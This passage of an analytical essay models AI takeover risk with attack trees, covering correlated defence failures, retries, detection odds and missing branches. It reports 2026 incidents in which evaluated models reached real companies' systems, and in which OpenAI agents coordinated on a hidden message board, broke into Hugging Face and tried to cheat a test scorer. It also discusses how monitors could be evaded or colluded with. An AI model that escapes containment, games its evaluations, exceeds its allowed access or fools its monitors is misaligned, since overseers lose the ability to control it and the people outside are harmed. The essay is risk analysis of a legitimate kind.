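- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, in money or performance, that developers skip it.
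- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** the AI begins pretending to share human aims early in its development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Hard to judge:** checking an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
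- **Bad generalisation:** the AI behaves well in training but not in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. A question mark means that Dung and Mai are undecided or that their summary and detailed discussion disagree.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
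| Human feedback: people rate the AI's answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback: another AI rates them using written principles | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering: developers adjust concepts inside the model | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
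| Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification: people split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | yes | no | ? | ? | no | no | yes |

The techniques in the first three rows have almost identical weaknesses. They are cheap and fit easily into existing training methods, and Dung and Mai attribute much of the overlap to that shared process. A developer who uses all three therefore has fewer than three independent protections. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the shared weaknesses but cost much more. Debate and representation engineering each mostly avoid the other's weaknesses, though no one has shown that they work together in a leading model. Bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

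Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but shares its weaknesses with other techniques. Suppose two layers of defence each fail 10% of the time, always together. The risk that both fail is then 10%. If the second layer instead fails 30% of the time but independently of the first, that risk is 3%.

The matrix, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, records reasoned judgements rather than measured failure rates. A condition is marked "yes" if it gives a technique any non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share a "yes" don't always fail together. Researchers can use the matrix to find where to look for correlation, but they can't get a beta factor from it.

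These techniques are meant to prevent misalignment, whereas the example tree assumes that a misaligned AI already exists. But if that AI got through training by deceiving its trainers, it has already shown some skill at hiding its intentions, so its chance at E should be higher than that of an AI whose misalignment didn't involve deception.

### Which common causes matter most for takeover?

Superhuman capability is the most important candidate for a common cause of failure because it could improve the AI's odds at nearly every leaf. The superhuman strategies that Carlsmith describes would affect several stages at once. But an AI's capability varies by task. It might be far better than any person at finding software flaws and still be unable to speed up the construction of a factory.

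In the version of the example tree where the AI may outclass the defences, the illustrative chance of takeover was 8.4%. If the hidden fact changes the probability of every leaf except I, which stays at 0.4, the chance falls to 4.7%. Keeping one stage equally hard for a cleverer AI removes almost half the risk, even though that stage's average strength is unchanged. Stages constrained by physical limits, such as the time it takes to build robots, are better candidates for this than stages that depend on monitors outwitting the AI.

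Shared software is a narrower common cause of failure. If thousands of organisations run the same operating system or security product, one flaw can make them all vulnerable, and an AI that finds the flaw can reuse the same attack on each of them. The flaw could affect C, E and R together if it gave access to computing power, monitoring systems and an opponent's infrastructure.

Defensive AIs may also be too similar to the attacker. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the monitor may share the attacker's blind spots, and the attacker can predict what the monitor will miss from what it would miss itself. The two may also collude. Dung and Mai note that AI feedback works even when the models giving and receiving it have the same starting point. Using the same starting point is convenient for developers, but it is close to the worst choice if the two models need to fail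 independently.

A common cause can also favour the defenders. A government that takes the danger seriously might fund better monitoring, protect data centres and prepare the public, which would lower the AI's chances at every stage. In the four-step example, the AI fails to outclass the defences three times out of four, and in those cases it is very unlikely to complete all four steps, as the AND-node requires. The overall risk depends heavily on the probability that the AI outclasses the defences, so evidence about that is more useful than a slightly better estimate for any one leaf.

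### One contractor, four AI developers

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned how much they all relied on one supplier, Irregular, which tests whether models can carry out cyber attacks in simulated networks. At each developer, a model under test reached the real internet and broke into outsiders' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. They treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

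It is less clear how far the four developers' incidents shared a cause. A spokesperson for Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular traced the disclosures up to that point to "a single evaluation scenario" and argued they were not really separate incidents.

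Anthropic's account doesn't fit that description, because its three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a real company's application. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate incidents.

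OpenAI's case also involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real website, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. The cause of Google's case is less clear. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes a model that guessed one set of passwords and found others in public repositories. It also gives Irregular's general explanation, which is accidental internet access and an overlapping name, but it doesn't establish that Google's test had the same fault. The evidence supports a shared contractor and accidental internet access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and probably at Google, but it doesn't show that the four incidents were identical.

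In OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating this as the same kind of failure as the misconfigured Irregular test. The two would be different leaves in an attack tree, and configuring the Irregular test correctly would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

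In Anthropic's tests, one false belief weakened several defences at once. The people in charge thought the environment was sealed and told the models so, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fair targets. They also ran the models without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products and says would have blocked the behaviour. An analyst who treated containment, safeguards and the model's own caution as three independent layers would have badly overestimated the protection.

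The models still showed some caution. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped by itself in all three of its cases. By then each model had already broken in. Neither company concluded that its models were pursuing aims of their own, so the incidents show how defences fail but provide little evidence about whether an AI would attempt a takeover.

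The danger of developers sharing a contractor depends on whether the harm goes through an OR gate or an AND gate. Suppose that any contractor has a 10% chance of leaving a test connected to the internet (another invented figure). Four developers with separate, independent contractors have a 34.4% chance of at least one leak and a 0.01% chance of all four leaking. If they share one contractor and its mistake affects every customer, both chances are 10%. Sharing is therefore safer if a single escaped AI is enough for disaster, but much worse if the danger comes from several AIs escaping at once and overwhelming the people who respond.

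Sharing also meant that news of the fault spread quickly once somebody looked for it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI says it learned of its own incident from Irregular two days later. But the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, so none of the companies had noticed the fault for about three months.

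## What happens when a failed step can be tried again?

In the calculations so far, the AI gets one try at each stage, but many stages can be retried. An AI that can't rent computing power from one company can apply to another, and it can try a new password a fraction of a second after a wrong one. A stage that the AI can retry is an OR-node whose children are the separate attempts. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the AI gets through the stage with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. If a plan is an AND of four stages and the AI can retry all of them, the plan becomes an AND of four ORs.

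### Why kept progress matters

In the example tree, with its invented numbers, the AI gets through E 30% of the time with one try and 83% with five. The table compares an AI that can retry each stage separately with one that must restart the whole plan after any failure.

| Number of tries | Takeover if the AI retries each stage and keeps its progress (illustrative) | Takeover if it restarts the whole plan (illustrative) |
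|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 25.9% |

With five tries, neither AI attempts any stage more than five times. But the one that restarts needs all four stages to succeed in the same try, so its success at C is wasted whenever it then fails at E. The AI that keeps its progress needs each stage to succeed only once, at any time. With unlimited tries, it would need about 10 stage attempts on average to finish the plan, compared with about 62 for an AI that went back to C after every failure.

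Stolen passwords, rented servers and lessons from earlier failures can all outlast a setback. But the AI has to keep evading detection until its control is irreversible, and failure usually means that somebody has noticed. If the AI has five tries at every stage, the illustrative chance of takeover is 70.9%. With only one try at evading detection (E) and five at each of the other stages, it is 25.6%.

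### What a failed try costs

Suppose that each failed try has a probability $d$ of ending the whole plan, because the defenders notice the failure and shut the AI down. Otherwise the AI tries the same stage again, as often as it needs to. Its chance $s$ of eventually getting through the stage is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of failing, surviving and succeeding later:

$$s = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,s \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}$$

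With the invented numbers of the example tree, this gives:

| Chance $d$ that a failed try ends the plan | C | E | I | R | Takeover (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 30% | 40% | 42% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 46% | 57% | 60% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 81% | 87% | 88% | 58% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In terms of odds, the formula divides the AI's one-try odds by $d$. At E, one-try odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7 if one failure in ten ends the plan.

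An AND-node protects defenders much less if the attacker can fail at any stage without consequence. At $d = 0$, the attacker can keep retrying each of the four stages until it succeeds, so the only uncertainty is how long that takes. To preserve the AND-node's protection, defenders need to both detect failures and respond to them, because an alarm that nobody acts on leaves $d$ at zero.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that the AI has unlimited time and that a failure at any stage can lead to discovery. Stage E already covers part of that risk, so an analyst who uses $d$ throughout the tree should reserve E for discoveries that don't follow from a failed attempt, to avoid counting the same discovery twice.

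$d$ is also unlikely to stay constant during a takeover attempt, because it depends on who can see the failure, and outsiders may see little. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They concluded that public information can reveal some signs, such as unexpected network connections, but isn't enough by itself to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders can see less when an AI moves from cloud services to its own machines. The researchers also warn that people check an AI's work less carefully as it proves useful. Their framework is exploratory and nobody has validated it against a real case, but these are plausible reasons to expect $d$ to fall as a plan advances.

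### A 32-step attack without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a long attack in which failure had almost no consequences. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), this Anthropic model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

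If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would imply a 96% chance at each step, and a 60% chance would imply 98%. At 96% per step, a run would complete about 18 steps on average, but the observed average was 22. The later steps may therefore have been harder than the early ones, though ten runs are too few to be confident of that.

A model can try several ways past the same obstacle within a run, so a single try can have less than a 96% chance of working. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets five independent tries at each step. It then needs only a 48% chance per try to finish 30% of its runs. With one try at each step and the same 48% chance, it would finish about one run in 13 billion. Retries like these may explain why the models got further when they could use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's tests,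 performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run.

An attacker can also repeat the whole run. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five independent runs give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 60% chance, five give 99%. An attacker who loses nothing by failing would care more about these figures than about the success rate of one run.

But the network had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The tests provide evidence about $p$ but almost none about $d$. AISI's planned ranges with active defences might begin to provide evidence about $d$.

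### Parallel attempts in the Hugging Face incident

Many attempts can happen at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

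The message board let the group keep its progress. When one agent found a way forward, others reproduced it and started from there. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the test, because the results would help the group. Others arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, so the group lost little when a run failed and could still learn from it.

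OpenAI's technical report describes how long it took the company to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They take it offline and block the routes the agents had used. |
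| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by exploiting another flaw in the same service. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and begin containment. |

Twenty-three days passed between the June alert and containment. In June the defenders detected the failure but didn't respond, so its $d$ was effectively zero. In early July they responded, but removed only particular routes and left the agents' wider methods intact. The leaders of the response didn't yet understand that agents were coordinating through a message board. Agents trained while the earlier board existed set up a new one within about a day of the restart.

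Later runs could also build on the progress of earlier ones. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An attacker with such access might be able to lower $d$.

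The agents were trying to pass a test, not take over, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products and says would have detected the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, didn't examine how well OpenAI detected or contained the agents, so the account of the delay is OpenAI's own. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that made mistakes. Still, the incident is a documented case of many agents sharing their progress while their developer failed to act on the early signs.

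### When another try doesn't help

Retrying doesn't help if the obstacle never changes. Suppose E's illustrative 30% is the chance that the defenders' monitoring has a hole at all. A hundred tries are then no more likely to succeed than one. If all four stages were like this and independent of one another, the chance of takeover would stay at 3.0% however often the AI tried.

Real obstacles are often partly fixed, so a hidden common cause can link repeated tries at a single defence, just as it can link different defences. With the same invented odds as in the earlier four-step example, where the AI outclasses the defences one time in four, five tries raise its chance from 30% to 56%, compared with 83% if the tries were independent. After several failures, the AI also has reason to think that the defences are too good for it and to try something else.

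Many of the agents at OpenAI were in that position. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so no number of attempts would have solved those tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. These agents quickly worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to defeat this check without realizing that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

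Some steps allow only one try because they can't be undone. An AI that openly threatens a government can't return to being a trusted assistant, and one that kills the workers who maintain its power supply can't bring them back. Such steps are less final for a group, because an act that ruins one copy of an AI may do little harm to the others. The agents thought that anyone who had seen an answer obtained by cheating was permanently disqualified, so they warned newcomers not to look and recruited disqualified agents for risky experiments.

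Defenders can also learn from a failed attempt. If each failure at a stage halves the AI's chance on its next try, five tries at E succeed 48% of the time, and unlimited tries never do better than 49%. With the same rule at every stage of the example tree, five tries each give a 14% chance of takeover instead of 71%. (The halving is as invented as the rest.)

How much the defenders learn depends on what they fix. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Closing the flaws blocks a route, while faster alerts raise $d$ for routes that nobody has found yet. METR wants investigators of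 such incidents to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found the July compromise.

### Re-planning

When one route is closed, a planner looks for another. The OR rule already allows for the simplest kind of re-planning, but it treats the routes as unconnected. In practice, a failed attempt to steal compute may make suppliers more careful, or teach the AI how they check their customers. The AI may also switch to a route that isn't in the tree, or change its approach to another stage. For example, if it fails to stay hidden, it might try to become too useful to switch off.

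A static attack tree can't represent retries or the order of steps because it records only which leaves the AI has completed. It can't show that two attempts to steal compute failed before a third succeeded, or whether the theft came before or after the AI went into hiding.

A sequential AND-node, or SAND, requires its children to succeed in order from left to right. Analysts call a tree that contains a SAND "dynamic". Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues illustrate the difference between a SAND and an ordinary AND-node with a pickpocket. A lucky thief has to walk up to the victim before a traffic accident distracts everyone, so the order matters. A skilled thief also has to walk up to the victim, but his quick fingers are always available, so an ordinary AND-node is enough. In their notation, $a \prec b$ means that step $a$ must be complete before step $b$ starts.

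In the example tree, C would usually come before R, because an AI needs hardware before it can fight. Putting the stages in order doesn't change the illustrative 3.0% if the AI still gets one independent try at each. E also fits badly into any sequence, since it runs alongside the other stages. Ordering the stages also makes the mathematics harder, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an efficient general method for dynamic trees in which branches share leaves.

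Accounting for retries requires a state-based model, which describes the situations the attacker can be in and the chance of moving from one to another. Petri nets and timed automata are two families of such models already used to analyse attack trees. The formula with $d$ comes from a very small model with three states, in which the AI is still trying, has reached the next stage, or has been stopped for good. A larger model for the example tree might have 17 states, one for each combination of stages that the AI currently holds and one for being stopped.

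In a state-based model, the AI can also move backward. Suppose a failed try ends the plan only one time in ten, but after the other failures the defenders clear out the AI's footholds, so it has to start again from C. The illustrative chance of takeover is then 23%, compared with 58% if the AI keeps its progress. Defenders who can't catch the AI may still lower its chances considerably by making it start again, provided they find everything it left behind.

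The more realistic model needs a probability for each possible move between states, and analysts have even less evidence for these than for the leaves. A sensible compromise is to keep the tree and ask, for each stage, how many tries the AI gets, what it keeps after a failure, and who would notice.

### Does humanity get one try while the AI gets many?

A common argument for pessimism is that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligent AI. Takeover is irreversible by definition, so people can't learn from the attempt that succeeds. If an AI's attempt fails, other copies or later models may try again. The defenders therefore have to stop every attempt, which is an AND over attempts. If each attempt in an endless series independently had the example tree's illustrative 3.0% chance of success, one would eventually succeed.

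The usual reply is that a failed attempt warns the defenders, so the next one has less than the original 3.0% chance of success. If each failure halved the chance for the next attempt, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds would stay below 6%. If each failure cut it by a tenth, the limit would be about 26%. Each failure also lets humans practise stopping a takeover. So the disagreement is largely about how much people learn from a failure, compared with how much the AI's side learns and how quickly new models improve.

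The failure also has to be visible. People would notice a failed coup, but a refused application for cloud computing looks like ordinary business. A patient AI would retry the quiet stages as often as necessary and leave the conspicuous ones until last, so the first warning would come when it already had its hardware and supplies. In the example tree, suppose the AI can retry C and I until it succeeds, while a single failure at E or R ends the plan. The illustrative chance of takeover is then 12.7%, the same as if C and I weren't in the tree.

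The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it, by 25 July. Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines and published a warning before it knew whose agents they were. But the signs in May and June had not been enough to stop the tests, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of those signs could have led to an earlier response. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer and took little trouble to hide from people, so they left thousands of messages for investigators to read. Agents that wanted to deceive their developer would presumably leave fewer, and a failure that nobody recognises doesn't lower the next attempt's chance of success.

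## How much do the missing branches matter?

An AI that keeps looking for a way through may find one that isn't on the tree. Schneier says that even his attack tree for a safe is incomplete, and he asks readers what other attacks they can think of. He advises analysts to give a finished tree to someone else to add nodes, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. Even then, he says, there is always a chance that they forgot an attack.

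An analyst can also forget something the attacker needs, which makes the calculated chance of takeover too high, whereas a forgotten route makes it too low. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because the size of each depends on where in the tree the gap is.

### Why the position of a gap matters

The table shows what happens to the example tree if it turns out to have one gap. As before, all the numbers are invented.

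| What the analyst left out | Takeover (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| A fourth route under R, with a 0.2 chance of success | 3.8% |
| A second route to E, with a 0.2 chance | 4.3% |
| A fifth required stage, with a 0.5 chance | 1.5% |
| A route that bypasses all four stages, with a 0.05 chance | 7.8% |

A fourth way to overcome human opposition raises R from 42.4% to 53.9%, but the AI still has to get through C, E and I. Even if the forgotten route were certain to work, takeover would rise only to 7.0%. A bypass that fails 19 times in 20 does more damage than that, because it needs none of the four stages. If the listed branches succeed with probability $p$ and an independent bypass succeeds with probability $u$, then:

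$$P(\text{Takeover}) = u + (1-u)\,p$$

The total can't fall below $u$, which is 5% in this example, however much the defenders spend on the listed branches. If they cut the chance of success through those branches to a tenth of its value, the total falls only from 7.8% to 5.3%. Discovering a forgotten stage doesn't lower the total much either, unless the bypass needs that stage too. With both the fifth stage and the bypass in the tree, the illustrative chance is 6.4%.

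Whether anything could bypass all four stages depends on how broadly the analyst defines them. In Sotala's gradual takeover, people hand over control a little at a time, so the AI has no need to steal computing power, hide or fight. An analyst could draw this as a bypass, or could broaden the stages to include it, so that E, for example, becomes "nobody stops the AI". A tree with such broad stages has few gaps in its structure. But the analyst must then estimate the probability of "nobody stops the AI" without knowing all the ways it could happen, so forgetting a route causes an error in the estimate rather than in the tree's structure.

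### An experiment with a car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a tree has large gaps. Their tree listed reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch they could see.

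People who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics:

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
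| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds up what the full-tree group gave to "other" and to the removed branches. People who saw a pruned tree gave "other" 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as the full-tree group did, but they should have given it six to eight times as much to account for the removed branches. Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches that were still visible. In the first pruned group, for example, the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% in the full-tree group.

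A second study repeated the result and found another that matters more for takeover. People who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. Leaving out branches therefore lowered their estimate of the root, as well as changing how they divided it among the branches.

On the same pruned tree, the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved only 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, but these figures seem to show a larger difference. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still didn't adjust fully for missing branches.

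The experiment also has no independent record of why cars fail to start. Its standard is the estimates of people who saw the full tree, and a long list of causes might lead people to exaggerate each one. The results show that people's answers depend heavily on the diagram they see, but not that the fuller diagram gives better answers.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. A diagram brings the listed causes to mind and leaves out the rest. The second is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to, since somebody might count a flat battery as an ignition problem. The third is credibility, people's trust that a diagram includes everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that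 ambiguity sometimes made them worse. If that is right, just telling people that a takeover tree is incomplete probably won't correct their estimates, but making them name some missing routes might do more.

Even good engineers leave out branches. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. They also describe how dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up. Something similar could happen with AI if good monitoring leads people to give a system more power than they otherwise would. A tree that shows monitoring only as an obstacle to the AI would leave out this risk.

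### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

An "other" branch accounts only for omissions that fit somewhere in the tree. The analyst may also have the wrong gates, treat related steps as independent, or make a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include all such errors in a single formula. Let $s$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $x$ the chance of catastrophe if it is, and $y$ the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. Then:

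$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = s\,x + (1-s)\,y$$

A risk report gives only $x$, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose $x$ is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in 1,000 too. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The reader's overall estimate is therefore about 1,000 times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

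One in 1,000 is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also underestimate how often they are wrong. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time.

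Experts can miss an important branch even when they know the stakes. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, and it yielded 15. Their model omitted a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. This was an ordinary omission, since the designers understood the relevant physics well enough. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

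The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had a subtler flaw. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. It had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far more than the risk it was meant to measure. The wider safety argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions and haven't destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flaw in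 a safety argument doesn't have to mean the danger was greater than people thought.

For AI takeover, the formula distorts very small estimates the most. Dung and Mai's ten layers of defence, for example, have a one in 10 billion chance of all failing if they are independent. But if there is a 1% chance that they are not independent, and in that case a 10% chance that all ten fail, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, or ten million times as high.

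The example tree's 3.0% is much less sensitive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the tree's structure is badly wrong. If the chance of takeover in that case is 10%, the overall estimate rises to 4.4%, and if it is 1%, the estimate falls to 2.6%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Doubt raises very low estimates because almost any alternative is higher, and it lowers very high estimates because almost any alternative is lower. An argument that makes takeover 99% likely, with a 10% chance of being flawed and a 20% chance of takeover if it is, supports an estimate of about 91%.

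Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flawed argument doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities balance out. They also show how to reduce the doubt by finding further arguments that don't depend on the first. For example, a study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that even those that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous one would have to. Finally, it used the survival of dense old stars to argue that even stable, uncharged black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. A safety case for an AI system would be stronger if it likewise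 included arguments that still hold when the takeover tree is wrong.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

On a more pessimistic view, the branches missing from a takeover tree matter more than everything on it. Yudkowsky argues for this view with a chess analogy, and he and Soares were still making the case in 2025. A beginner playing a chess master can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the master's moves. If the beginner could predict them all, he would play as well as the master. Yudkowsky argues that people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

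In the example tree, this amounts to adding a leaf called "something nobody has thought of" and joining it to the root by OR. If the new leaf has a probability of 0.9, the probability of takeover is 90.3%. The rest of the tree adds only 0.3 percentage points, so a sceptic who shows that hacking, persuasion and force would all fail lowers the total by at most that much.

The argument is right that people's failure to think of a winning plan is weak evidence that none exists, at least when the opponent is much better at planning. People who accept it get impatient with requests for a detailed scenario because any scenario a human can write down is one that humans can foresee. But the beginner's confidence that a chess master will win comes from a long record of masters beating beginners under the same rules. There is no such record for superintelligences against humanity, so the argument depends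 on how similar the two contests are.

An AI takeover would differ from a chess game in some ways that favour humans. Chess players start with equal forces, see the whole board and take turns, so skill almost entirely decides who wins. A master who gives up a queen before the first move can lose to a decent club player. An AI would start with a much larger handicap, since humans own the data centres and power stations and can turn them off. It would also lack information that nobody has written down, and might have to get it through experiments that take time however clever it is.

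Yudkowsky's side can answer that open-ended rules help the cleverer player. A chess master can't win by bribing the referee or talking the opponent into resigning, but an AI could try the equivalent of both. The handicap will also shrink as people give AI systems more access and responsibility. I don't expect either reply to settle the matter for every AI, because the comparison with a master and a beginner is more convincing for a system that is far better than humans at nearly everything than for one with roughly human abilities and a few exceptional skills.

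A second problem for the argument is that physical requirements don't disappear as intelligence increases. To reach 90%, the unforeseen plan has to solve all four stages, including the supply of electricity and working hardware, not just defeat human opposition.

A pessimist can reply that humans also drew up the list of physical requirements. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is actually billions of years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay supplies extra heat. Kelvin missed a source of heat, but its discovery didn't show that the Earth could stay warm without one. Likewise, an AI will need energy from somewhere. We can be less sure that it will need today's power stations and their crews, because there may be ways of supplying energy that people don't know about.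 So stage I probably belongs in the tree, but its invented figure of 0.4 could be far too low for a superintelligence.

The third difficulty is that an unlisted branch can justify any number. The chess argument gives no reason to set the new leaf at 0.9 instead of 0.05. A sceptic could also argue from ignorance, adding an unlisted requirement with a tiny probability of being met on the grounds that people who have never tried to take over the world don't know what makes such attempts fail.

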